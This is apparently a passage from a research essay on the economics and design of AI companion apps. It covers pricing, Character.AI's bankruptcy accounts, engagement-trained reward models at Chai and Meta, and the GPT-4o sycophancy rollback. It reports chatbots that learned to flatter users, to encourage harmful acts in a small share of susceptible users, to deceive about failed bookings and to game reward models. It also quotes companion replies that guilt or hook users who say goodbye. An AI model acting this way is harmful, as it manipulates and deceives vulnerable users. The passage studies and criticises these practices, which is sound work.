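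Suppose a crisis protocol, a set procedure for detecting and responding to users in danger, costs the firm 20 cents per user per month in staff and computing. The margin falls to $9.80, and lifetime value falls by $2 to $98. If the protocol also annoys some users and churn rises to 10.5%, lifetime value falls to about $93, mostly because more users leave. But if users trust the product more and churn falls to 9.8%, lifetime value returns to $100. The protocol therefore pays for itself if it persuades 1 user in 500 each month not to leave.

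Suppose the firm adds a message that makes people feel guilty for leaving, and churn falls from 10% to 8%. The message costs almost nothing to write and adds $25 per user, or $2.5 million across 100,000 subscribers. If it seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, the firm gains $250,000 for each of the ten people harmed. The message remains profitable unless refunds, lawsuits and lost reputation cost the firm more than that per person harmed.

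The formula gives the same $25 whether a user stays because the companion remembers her sister's name or because leaving makes her feel cruel. A firm that uses it to rank features therefore has to rule out the manipulative ones first.

Testing makes the bias worse. A firm would normally test a feature by giving it to one group of users, withholding it from another, and comparing how many leave in a month. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in churn from 10% to 8%, it needs about 3,200 users in each group. It needs about 350,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting the fall from 10% to 9.8% that would pay for the crisis protocol. A small firm could therefore easily show that making users feel guilty is profitable, but might never have enough users to find out whether a safety feature is.

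The formula also assumes constant churn, although new users usually leave faster than old ones. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, established Character.AI users had a yearly churn of about 25%, or roughly 2.4% a month. At that rate, a $10 monthly margin gives a lifetime value of over $400. Cutting monthly churn by half a percentage point adds about $5 per user when churn is 10%, but about $110 when it is 2.4%. So the firm has most to gain from reducing churn among the users who are already most attached.

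### Subscriptions and metered use

Under a flat subscription, extra minutes add to the firm's computing costs without bringing in revenue, though the cost per message is small. Character.AI handled over 1 billion queries a day, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). That is about a thirtieth of a cent per query, so someone who sends 100 messages a day costs roughly $1 a month. The estimate is rough because the two figures may not cover the same months and some of the computing was probably used to train models.

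Doubling that person's use to 200 messages a day would cost the firm another $1 a month. With the illustrative margin of $10, the extra use is worth that cost if it reduces churn from 10% to below 9%. Given the link that Zhang and colleagues found between heavy use and staying, a product manager could reasonably expect it to. A flat subscription therefore removes the direct reward for increasing time in the app but leaves an indirect one. The most profitable customer pays for years and rarely opens the app, but firms may find it easier to keep customers who open it every night.

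Other AI products have had more trouble with flat fees. Muir Kocourková, in *AI has broken subscription app pricing models*, describes the strain on apps whose costs rise with every interaction. The newsletter writer rokosbas, in *The End Of Unlimited AI*, reports that firms selling coding tools have moved towards charging by use because their heaviest users cost more than the fee covers. Companion firms have less reason to do the same, because a subscriber would have to send about 1,000 messages a day to use up a $10 fee at Character.AI's average cost.

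Metering would also be bad for companion users. A firm that charges by the message profits most from people who can't stop, even if they enjoy the chatbot less than they used to. Metering's one advantage is that users see what their habit costs. A firm that needs to recover the cost of very heavy use could include a generous allowance in the subscription and charge only the computing cost of messages beyond it, so that it makes no profit on them.

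Most companion firms also offer a free basic version and try to sell users a better one. In a complaint against Character.AI, the Pennsylvania Department of State describes a $9.99 monthly plan that gives priority access, shortens delays and lets subscribers skip waiting rooms. The delays held down the firm's computing costs and may have helped some free users by interrupting long sessions. But the firm also earned money from the delays, because the users who least wanted to wait paid to avoid them.

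The timing of the first payment also matters. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* notes that an app that asks for a subscription early attracts only people willing to commit before they have formed a habit. Sacra treats this as a commercial drawback because fewer people sign up. Ethically it is an advantage, because users can still leave easily on the first day but may already be attached if a free app first asks for money in the third month.

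### Advertising and in-app purchases

Free users' conversations cost the firm money, so a firm without advertising has some reason to keep them short. Advertising can make longer conversations profitable. At Character.AI's average cost in 2025, another 100 messages make a profit if the advertisements shown alongside them bring in more than about 3 cents. A firm that relies on advertising will therefore want long sessions from everyone, including people who would never pay for a subscription.

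Advertisers also pay more to reach people they know something about, and companion users reveal a great deal. If someone tells a companion about a divorce, a lawyer or a dating app might pay well to reach them that evening. A firm that sold this access would be using what someone confided against them, which the duty of loyalty proposed by Richards and Hartzog would forbid. Advertisements placed outside conversations and not based on what users have said are easier to defend, though they would still reward the firm for time users spend in the app. Character.AI tested something closer to this, according to Sacra, by letting brands advertise in a social feed next to content that users had made with AI.

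In-app purchases, such as gifts or clothes for a character, are harder to judge because much depends on who buys them. A subscriber to a $10 plan can't spend more than $10 a month, but in-app purchases have no such limit. In mobile games, a small minority of players accounts for most of this spending. If companions follow the same pattern, a few very attached users could provide much of the revenue, and the average revenue per user wouldn't show it. A monthly spending limit would prevent the worst cases and cost the firm very little, unless the firm depends on a few people spending heavily.

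### Charging for intimacy

Replika makes money mainly by selling a closer relationship with its companion. According to Sacra, its help pages present the subscription as the way to unlock voice calls, roleplay, relationship modes, coping tools and customisation. Adults may reasonably pay for romantic roleplay, as they pay for romantic novels, but a firm that charges for romance earns more if the free character flirts and then stops at the paywall. A team could arrive at this behaviour simply by testing which conversations lead to the most sales. The firm can avoid this by advertising the paid features in the app's menus and not having the character promote them.

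Once a user has become attached to a partner behind a paywall, the firm can also raise the price. The user can't buy the same partner elsewhere, so they may pay far more than they would have agreed to at the start. A firm could rule this out by promising existing subscribers that their original price will rise no faster than inflation.

Coping tools should not be a paid feature. People are likely to look for them when distressed, so a firm that charges for them asks for money when users are least able to compare alternatives. Charging also keeps the tools from everyone who can't pay. A firm that accepts a duty to reduce foreseeable harm should include them in the basic product, as carmakers do with seat belts.

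### Selling to health and care providers

A firm can also sell its companion to a hospital, insurer or care service, which gives it to patients or residents. New York State's Office for the Aging, for example, has supplied the tabletop companion ElliQ to older residents since 2022. A buyer that pays a fixed price per person has no reason to want long sessions. It may want evidence that the companion helps people before it renews the contract, which gives the firm a commercial reason to find out whether it does.

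But the provider's interests can differ from the user's. A care home might buy companions to employ fewer people, and a resident who loses an hour of human company a day could be worse off even if the companion works well. The provider may also accept weak evidence. The New York agency announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among ElliQ users, whereas the chatbot in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues reduced loneliness by about a fifth over a single session. A contract could address both problems by requiring a comparison group and guaranteeing that human visits continue.

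This route is also slow and expensive if the firm makes medical claims. The Woebot app, a therapy chatbot designed by psychologists, shut down in 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost of meeting the US medical regulator's requirements.

### Character.AI's accounts

Character.AI tried several of these models before it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It first sold subscriptions, then added in-app advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, described the results in a court declaration, which Koebler reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). Bot Mutiny relays the main figures from Koebler's report, shown below in millions of dollars a month. The 2026 costs are monthly averages for January to August, when computing cost $56.1 million in total and staff cost $19.7 million.

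| Item | $ million a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources at its peak | 5.3 |
| Loss as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million and was at times below $1 million. The peak is equivalent to about 280,000 people paying $9.99, or 1.4% of 20 million monthly users. Total revenue peaked at $5.3 million, so at least $2.5 million of that came from advertising and other sources. The firm had gone from charging its keenest users to depending heavily on revenue that grows with time spent in the app.

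Computing cost the firm about 50 cents per user per month in 2025, averaged over 20 million users, while revenue at its peak was about 27 cents. The firm therefore lost money on the typical user, and more such users would have increased the loss. Paying subscribers were profitable, but there were far too few of them. The firm would have needed about 950,000 subscribers, more than three times its peak, to cover just computing and salaries in 2026 from subscriptions.

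For a while investors made up the difference. Character.AI reached a valuation of over $1 billion in March 2023 with no revenue, as Harrison Dupré recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It raised $150 million in that round, enough for about 11 months of computing at the 2024 rate. A firm in this position depends on investors' hopes for future revenue, which it sustains by showing how many people use the product and for how long. Usage that loses money can therefore still help it raise the next round. Although it isn't visible in a product's pricing, this may be the industry's strongest incentive to increase engagement.

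### The causes of the bankruptcy

Character.AI's explanations vary with the audience. In its public statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and does not mention the cost of computing. In its court papers, it puts high costs first. Bot Mutiny quotes an application saying these costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", contributed to the lack of cash. Adams wrote in his declaration that the firm had struggled with profitability "at all times".

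The accounts fit the version in the court papers. In 2026, computing alone cost $7 million a month, more than the firm's revenue in its best month. Even if revenue had stayed at its peak and the firm had paid nothing for lawyers, offices or app-store commissions, computing and salaries would have left it losing $4.2 million a month. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) says that monthly revenue exceeded $5.3 million, whereas Bot Mutiny calls that figure the peak. The firm would still have lost money unless revenue had been nearly twice that figure.

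Legal costs were a burden. Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over injuries to underage users. Bot Mutiny's account of the declaration gives no figure for legal spending, but the company's finances suggest an upper limit. If revenue in August was at its peak, a loss of $8 million to $9 million implies total costs of about $13 million to $14 million. Computing and salaries cost $9.5 million, which leaves $4 million to $5 million for everything else, including lawyers. That remainder would be smaller if revenue was below its peak. Koebler reports that the company described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

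These monthly figures probably understate the effect of the lawsuits, because a firm losing this much money depends on new investors. In 2025 Character.AI was looking for a buyer or hundreds of millions of dollars in funding, according to *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*. An investor who might accept years of losses would be more reluctant to share in damages for children's deaths. Some of its rivals did not have the same difficulty, since, as Koebler points out, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money and Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising. So the lawsuits may well have helped determine when the firm failed, even though it needed rescuing because of its running costs.

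Safety measures are the least convincing explanation. The most drastic one was the ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, which took effect in late November 2025, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). By then the firm had spent nearly two years paying more for computing than it ever earned. The ban lost it some revenue, but the amount is not public. Even if minors had accounted for half of peak revenue, or $2.65 million a month, recovering all of it would have covered only about a third of the loss in August 2026. The ban also saved the computing those conversations had used, and the average user cost the firm more than they brought in.

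Cost-cutting may have done more to drive customers away. Adams wrote that the firm moved to cheaper hardware, adapted openly available models instead of developing its own, and cut staff. This reduced computing costs by about half from 2024 to 2026. Koebler argues that these and other changes made the product worse. If he is right, some subscribers may have left because the characters became duller. Many employees also left, saying they doubted the company would survive.

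Character.AI gave an expensive product to about 20 million people, very few of whom paid. With the same costs, it would have been in serious trouble even without any lawsuits. Its accounts therefore don't support the claim that a companion firm can't afford to be safe, which managers elsewhere may cite it to prove, or the claim campaigners may make that harming users is unprofitable.

### Other firms' revenue

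Demand for companions was not the problem, since companion apps earned $150 million on phones between January and March 2026, over 12 times what they earned in the same months of 2023, according to PYMNTS. Several firms earned more per user than Character.AI did, according to these estimates from Sacra. The Character.AI revenue figure comes from Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat*.

| Firm | Revenue a year | Users | Revenue per user a year |
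|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, July 2025 | about $30 million | about 20 million a month | about $1.50 |
| Chai | about $40 million | over 10 million | under $4 |
| Replika | $24 million to $30 million | about 2 million a month | $12 to $15 |

The estimates come from different dates, and firms don't all count users in the same way. Chai's revenue per user would be about $10 if it had the 4 million active users that De Freitas and colleagues gave. Still, Replika seems to have a tenth of Character.AI's users and earn roughly as much as Character.AI did in mid-2025, mainly because more of Replika's revenue comes from subscriptions. Sacra reports that Chai keeps its costs down by running smaller models of its own. That may be sensible, but a firm that does this should check that the smaller model is still good at recognising a user in danger.

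None of this shows that Replika or Chai makes a profit, because profit also depends on expenses. There also seem to be no published accounts of a companion firm that is profitable and can show that its design improves users' well-being. Several firms claim to care about well-being, but that isn't evidence that their products improve it. A convincing example would need audited profits and a trial in which users did better than a comparison group over several months.

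Google, Meta and OpenAI don't need to make money from companions. Sacra points out that they can offer character chat at a loss to keep people using their other products. They can therefore afford good safety measures more easily than a small firm can, and they have less excuse for omitting them. But they still gain from attachment, because someone who is fond of a character on a social network has another reason to open the network every day.

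Revenue per user limits what an independent firm can spend on protecting each user. At 20 cents a month, the illustrative crisis protocol costs $2.40 per user a year, which is more than Character.AI earned from the average user in mid-2025 but only 16% to 20% of what Replika earns per user. A firm can do this calculation before launch. If protecting a user costs more than the average user brings in, the firm can charge more of its users, find a cheaper protocol that works as well, or admit fewer free users until it can afford to protect them.

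## Choosing what the model is trained and measured on

A firm can't train a chatbot directly on subscription renewals, because a renewal comes weeks after any one reply and depends on hundreds of them. Engineers instead train on something they can count in the conversation that tends to rise with revenue. The choice of measure largely determines how the companion behaves.

Chai Research, which makes the Chai app, published an unusually open account of how it did this. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an effort to make users more likely to return and gives the formulas, labels and test results.

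### From a retention target to a reply

Chai's commercial target was retention after 30 days, which takes 30 days to measure. For most decisions the team used a faster measure, mean conversation length:

mean conversation length = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ) ÷ m

Here m is the number of conversations, n₁ is the number of messages the user sent in the first one, n₂ the number in the second, and so on.

The team then needed a verdict on each reply. Paying people to judge millions of replies would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers took their labels from what users did next. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. Suppose a user writes six messages and gets six replies, and K is 2:

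| Reply | User messages after it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | engaging |
| 2 | 4 | engaging |
| 3 | 3 | engaging |
| 4 | 2 | engaging |
| 5 | 1 | not engaging |
| 6 | 0 | not engaging |

The team used these labels to train a small reward model. The model takes a reply and the end of the preceding conversation as input and outputs R(r), the estimated probability that reply r is engaging.

The chatbot itself was GPT-J, an openly available model that the team had tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. Each time a user wrote, GPT-J drafted N candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score:

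reply sent = argmax R(r), for r in {r₁, r₂, …, r_N}

Chai normally drafted four candidate replies and showed the user only the one with the highest score, called the "argmax". Drafting 16 made conversations about 14% longer than drafting four, but it took four times as much computing, and every extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

If flattery or cliffhangers tended to be followed by more messages in the data, Chai's reward model would score them highly, and users would see more of them. This could happen without anyone at Chai instructing the chatbot to keep people talking.

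### Results on Chai's users

The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer and a rise in retention of more than 30%, from tests on groups of 10,000 new users. The abstract presents the second figure as a consequence of the first, but they don't come from the same comparison. In the 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models, each trained on a different label, with a chatbot that had none:

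| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative, with a margin of about 4.5 points either way. If 10% of users would have stayed for 30 days without a reward model, a 30% rise means 13% stayed.

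Users of the app can press a button to replace a reply they dislike. Training the model on how people used that button barely lengthened conversations, but it improved retention twice as much as training on whether people kept writing. Replies that satisfy people seem to bring them back more than replies that keep them writing, so a firm that maximises time in the app may not be serving its own interests well.

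That is somewhat encouraging for anyone hoping that safety and revenue are compatible, but a user can be satisfied with every reply and still be worse off after a month.

### What the labels leave out

Suppose the woman in the six-turn conversation was upset about a quarrel with her sister. The fifth reply suggested calling her sister, the woman said she would, and the sixth reply wished her luck. Both replies would get the same label as a boring reply. If the companion had instead told her that her sister never valued her, and she had stayed another hour to talk about it, that reply would be labelled engaging, because the label records whether she kept writing but not why.

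The reward model also takes only the last 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, as input, so it can't distinguish a user's first ten minutes from their sixth hour. It can't detect that a user is lonely, drunk or suicidal unless the last few messages show it.

Chai's measure includes only conversations of up to 100 messages. Irvine and colleagues set this limit because a few very long conversations make an average unstable. On one day in October 2022, the app had about 531,000 conversations, of which 1.2%, or over 6,000, ran past 500 messages. The statistical reason for the limit is sound, but it means the team judged each version without looking at the sessions in which overuse would be easiest to see.

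Asking users to rate replies doesn't solve the problem. Chai requested star ratings for 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum. Reward models trained on ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%. The ratings also don't measure how someone feels the next morning.

One easy fix for a firm that uses continued conversation as a training signal is to detect when a user says goodbye and leave the last few replies out of the training data. The reward model would then no longer learn to score a good ending as a failure.

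### Chai and Meta since 2023

A reward model that only picks the best of four drafts is limited in how far it can change a companion. A reply the chatbot would write once in 1,000 attempts can reach the user at most about once in 250. Reinforcement learning removes that limit because it changes the chatbot itself, so a rare reply with a high score can become common.

Chai took that step within months. Chai Research says in its timeline that in May 2023 it trained its model to make chat sessions less likely to end. The next month it deployed a larger reward model, trained on 100 million signals, to lengthen sessions and reduce requests for a different reply. Newer training methods raised engagement by 20% in 2024 and another 15% in March 2025. That November the company began work on much larger models with the goal of "increasing user revenue and screentime". It reports that both rose by 25%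 in December, after it put such models into the app.

So the company's stated target has moved closer to revenue since 2023. Its sales have also grown, from about $40 million by Sacra's estimate to over $100 million a year, according to *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a company press release published on PR Newswire in July. In it, Chai's chief executive, William Beauchamp, says a new safety system should also protect users' long-term well-being. The release describes more human oversight and staff trying to break the safeguards, but it gives no measure of well-being to compare with a 25% rise in screen time.

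Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward model learned from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Other reward models learned from users' behaviour to predict, for example, whether someone would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

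Meta A/B tested each public version, randomly giving some users the new version and others the old one. Seven of eight new versions increased engagement over seven days. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them.

The twelfth version's failure is more instructive. The reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet real users engaged with it slightly less deeply. The chatbot had learned to score well on the reward model without becoming more engaging. Nie and colleagues now treat any such rate above 65% as a warning. This is a good safeguard for engagement, but it wouldn't stop a version that actually kept people longer by making them dependent.

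They also found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and compliments, so a model trained on thumbs-up learns to flatter. Chai's label has roughly the opposite fault, since it counts these farewells as failures. Because of the thumbs-up bias and others, Meta uses such signals to help select training examples rather than as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

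Meta does block versions that fail its safety checks. However, the paper tracks twelve traits of replies, including emoji, lists and a preachy tone, but not sycophancy. A week is also too short to see attachment build up as it did over a month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

### Models that single out susceptible users

Researchers have produced a much worse form of Meta's flattery problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small safety-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The chatbot began encouraging them within a few rounds of training.

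Few real users would reward that, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible and had the rest react sensibly. Even when only 2% of them were susceptible, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. It could pick them out from other cues even when the description didn't call them gullible.

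An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of careful advice, but only 30% of susceptible users do, while 90% of susceptible users approve of encouragement. Giving everyone careful advice earns 79.0% approval overall. Giving the susceptible 2% encouragement instead raises that to 80.2%. Approval among the other 98% stays the same, so in an A/B test the result would look like a small improvement. The summary that a companion app keeps of each user makes it easier to treat susceptible users differently.

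The usual defences did poorly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. Mixing in safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped falsely telling users that a failed booking had gone through and began talking them out of the trip.

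The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harm, so the experiment shows what training does if such people exist but doesn't measure how many there are. The models were also small by today's standards. Still, a companion firm has less reason than most firms to assume that no user would approve of bad advice from a character they love.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI gave user feedback more weight in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and was withdrawing it by April 28. Fortune reported that when a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the chatbot congratulated them on "stepping into something very big". OpenAI later acknowledged that the update also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

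OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and gives each signal a weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

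Automated evaluations before release found nothing wrong with the version staff called HH, and users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. These users were also more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with over 40 current and former employees.

After talking to HH, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that it prolonged conversations and praised the user too much. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the problem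 before release but had no measurement of it to weigh against the A/B results. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update because users had responded well, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

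### Daily use and safety after the rollback

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from March called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. OpenAI did not restore an older, less flattering version because that version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Such reporting can't establish how many would have had a crisis anyway.

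GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered users less and pushed back more against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the group Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". The accompanying memo's goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

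Altman later told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Mint's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. These signals include the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic but had also increased daily use considerably. Magzter's copy of the story quotes someone who worked on the model calling the increase a "'wow' bump". Altman reportedly believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the feedback and could now benefit from it.

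He may have been right, since a firm can use a signal more carefully the second time. The evidence for a trade-off between daily use and safety is also incomplete. It consists of internal dashboards and staff recollections, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides flattery. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the loss of warmth was necessary for safety. But OpenAI's managers clearly believed they were giving up daily use for safety, and within months of the rollback they were under pressure to win that use back.

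### Weighted sums and harm limits

The obvious remedy is to add well-being to the target. A firm gives each version points for engagement and subtracts points for harm, then picks the highest total. Suppose it tests three versions on 100,000 users each and treats one seriously harmed user as equal to 100 retained ones. The alternative is a limit of 10 harmed users per 100,000, with the most engaging version inside the limit winning. These numbers are invented:

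| Version | Users retained | Users harmed | Retained − 100 × harmed | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 5 | 19,500 | yes |
| B | 22,000 | 10 | 21,000 | yes |
| C | 26,000 | 40 | 22,000 | no |

Compared with B, C retains 4,000 more users and harms 30 more people. The weighted sum selects C because the extra retention counts for more than the extra harm in that score. Under the harm limit, the choice is B.

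If the weight is raised to 200 retained users per harmed user, B beats C by 20,000 to 18,000. But if next year's version harms 40 people and retains 30,000, it scores 22,000 and wins. At any fixed weight, a product that retains enough users can offset any amount of harm. With the limit, a version that harms 40 people fails however many users it keeps.

A firm can apply a limit on harm during training as well as when choosing between finished versions. The training program measures harm as it goes, raises the penalty for harm whenever harm is above the limit, and lowers it when harm is below. At any one moment the training objective is still a weighted sum of engagement and harm, but because the weight on harm adjusts, a gain in engagement can't make up for exceeding the limit.

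The limit also has weaknesses. A firm under pressure can set it high, and in the example it allows B, which harms twice as many people as A, so the firm still has duties to prevent avoidable harm and to leave out manipulative features.

Measuring harm is harder. A model trained against a measure of harm learns to satisfy that measure. Williams and colleagues saw this when their chatbot stopped telling a lie that their filter caught and began nudging the user in a way the filter missed.

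### Guardrail metrics

For that reason, a firm also needs measures that it keeps out of training. A guardrail metric is a measure of harm that blocks the release of any change that worsens it, even if the change would raise revenue. OpenAI's promise to block releases over a model's behaviour is a guardrail of this kind, provided somebody has the authority to enforce it.

Useful guardrail metrics for a companion would include its score on a sycophancy test and the share of users who show signs of crisis. The firm could also track how many people talk for several hours a day, and how many want the companion more while liking it less, the pattern Kirk and colleagues measured. It should measure results separately for the heaviest users and those who seem most vulnerable, because an average would hide a model that mistreats 2% of people.

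Detecting rare harms again takes very large tests. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. A test group of 10,000, the size Chai used, would contain about seven such people. If the new version doubled that to 14, the difference could easily be due to chance. The firm needs about 34,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 620,000 in each for the same chance of detecting a 20% increase.

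A team that releases a version whenever it sees "no significant increase" in harm will approve almost anything, especially if the test is small. The firm should instead release a change only when the data rule out an increase larger than a limit it set beforehand. Psychosis is too rare for a small firm to test this way, but the firm can test for a more common warning sign, such as long daily use. If 5% of users normally talk for over three hours a day, about 8,000 people in each group are enough to detect a rise to 6%.

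Small numbers are also a reason to listen to testers. In April 2025, a handful of people at OpenAI who talked with the model noticed a problem that the A/B test had missed. A firm could let such a team hold a release until someone has written and run a test for their concern. For sycophancy, this need not take more than a few days.

### Asking users later

The last remedy is to ask users later, perhaps after a month, whether they are glad of the time they spent with the companion and would choose it again. Their answers are closer to what the firm ought to know than a thumbs-up, which shows that a reply felt good.

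Users' delayed answers are a poor signal for training individual replies. A user may have received 2,000 replies by the end of the month, and nobody can tell which ones influenced the answers. The answers are better suited to comparing whole versions of the model, alongside the guardrails.

Satisfaction surveys can also miss the worst experiences. A user in the middle of a delusion may give top marks to the companion that encouraged it, and someone who came to serious harm may never answer. Those who left in disgust won't see a survey inside the app. The firm should email a random sample of everyone who started that month, including those who have cancelled, and treat a low response rate among users of one version as a warning. It should also ask questions that don't depend on what people think of the companion, such as how they are sleeping and when they last saw a friend.

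## Designing how the companion treats a user who wants to leave

For most of a conversation, a firm can only guess whether the user wants to be there, but a user who writes "I think I'll log off now" has said they want to leave. Julian De Freitas, the Harvard marketing researcher who led the loneliness experiments with Jessie, chose to study goodbyes for this reason, as he explains in Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026). A reply that works against the user's wish to leave is a dark pattern, a design that gets people to act against their own intentions.

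### Goodbyes on six apps

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that leading companion apps answered over a third of goodbyes with some form of emotional manipulation. De Freitas's team chatted with six apps and said goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two people sorted them independently.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a well-being app, gave none. The usual average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31.2%. De Freitas says in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the number was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated".

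The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Curiosity hook | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
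| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as before | 3% |

A Replika spokesperson says in WIRED's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye* that the company designs its companion to let users log off easily and that it encourages breaks, but nearly a third of the companion's replies in the audit discouraged users from leaving.

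Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. None of its 200 replies used these tactics to keep users from leaving. That doesn't rule out an occasional lapse, but it suggests that a companion app can operate without them.

Chai's low figure is more surprising, because Chai openly trained its chatbot to make sessions less likely to end. Training for engagement evidently doesn't have to produce replies that try to keep users from leaving. The researchers could not tell whether the replies of this kind that they found came from training, the apps' prompts or something else. Their choice of characters may also explain some of the gap between apps. They picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, where users may have written some of them to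 be dramatic, whereas on Replika they made a new companion each time.

### Why people stay

To find out whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a friendly farewell or with one of five tactics, using wording from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

After the friendly farewell, people sent 0.23 further messages on average and left within 16 seconds. After the curiosity hook, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. After the other tactics, they sent between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

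The hook kept people in the conversation through curiosity rather than enjoyment. Anger explained some of the extra writing after all five tactics, but not how long people stayed. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and did not change enjoyment. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on attachment.

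People also kept writing out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which a user had replied to a manipulative message from the chatbot. Three-quarters of these users repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One kept reassuring a chatbot that claimed to fear being alone. A firm's dashboard would count all of these replies as engagement.

The firm gains very little directly. Three or four extra messages cost it about a tenth of a cent at Character.AI's average cost in 2025, and an app that carries advertising might show one more advertisement. The hook would earn the firm significant money only if it made people more likely to come back, which the experiments did not measure.

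### What manipulation costs the firm

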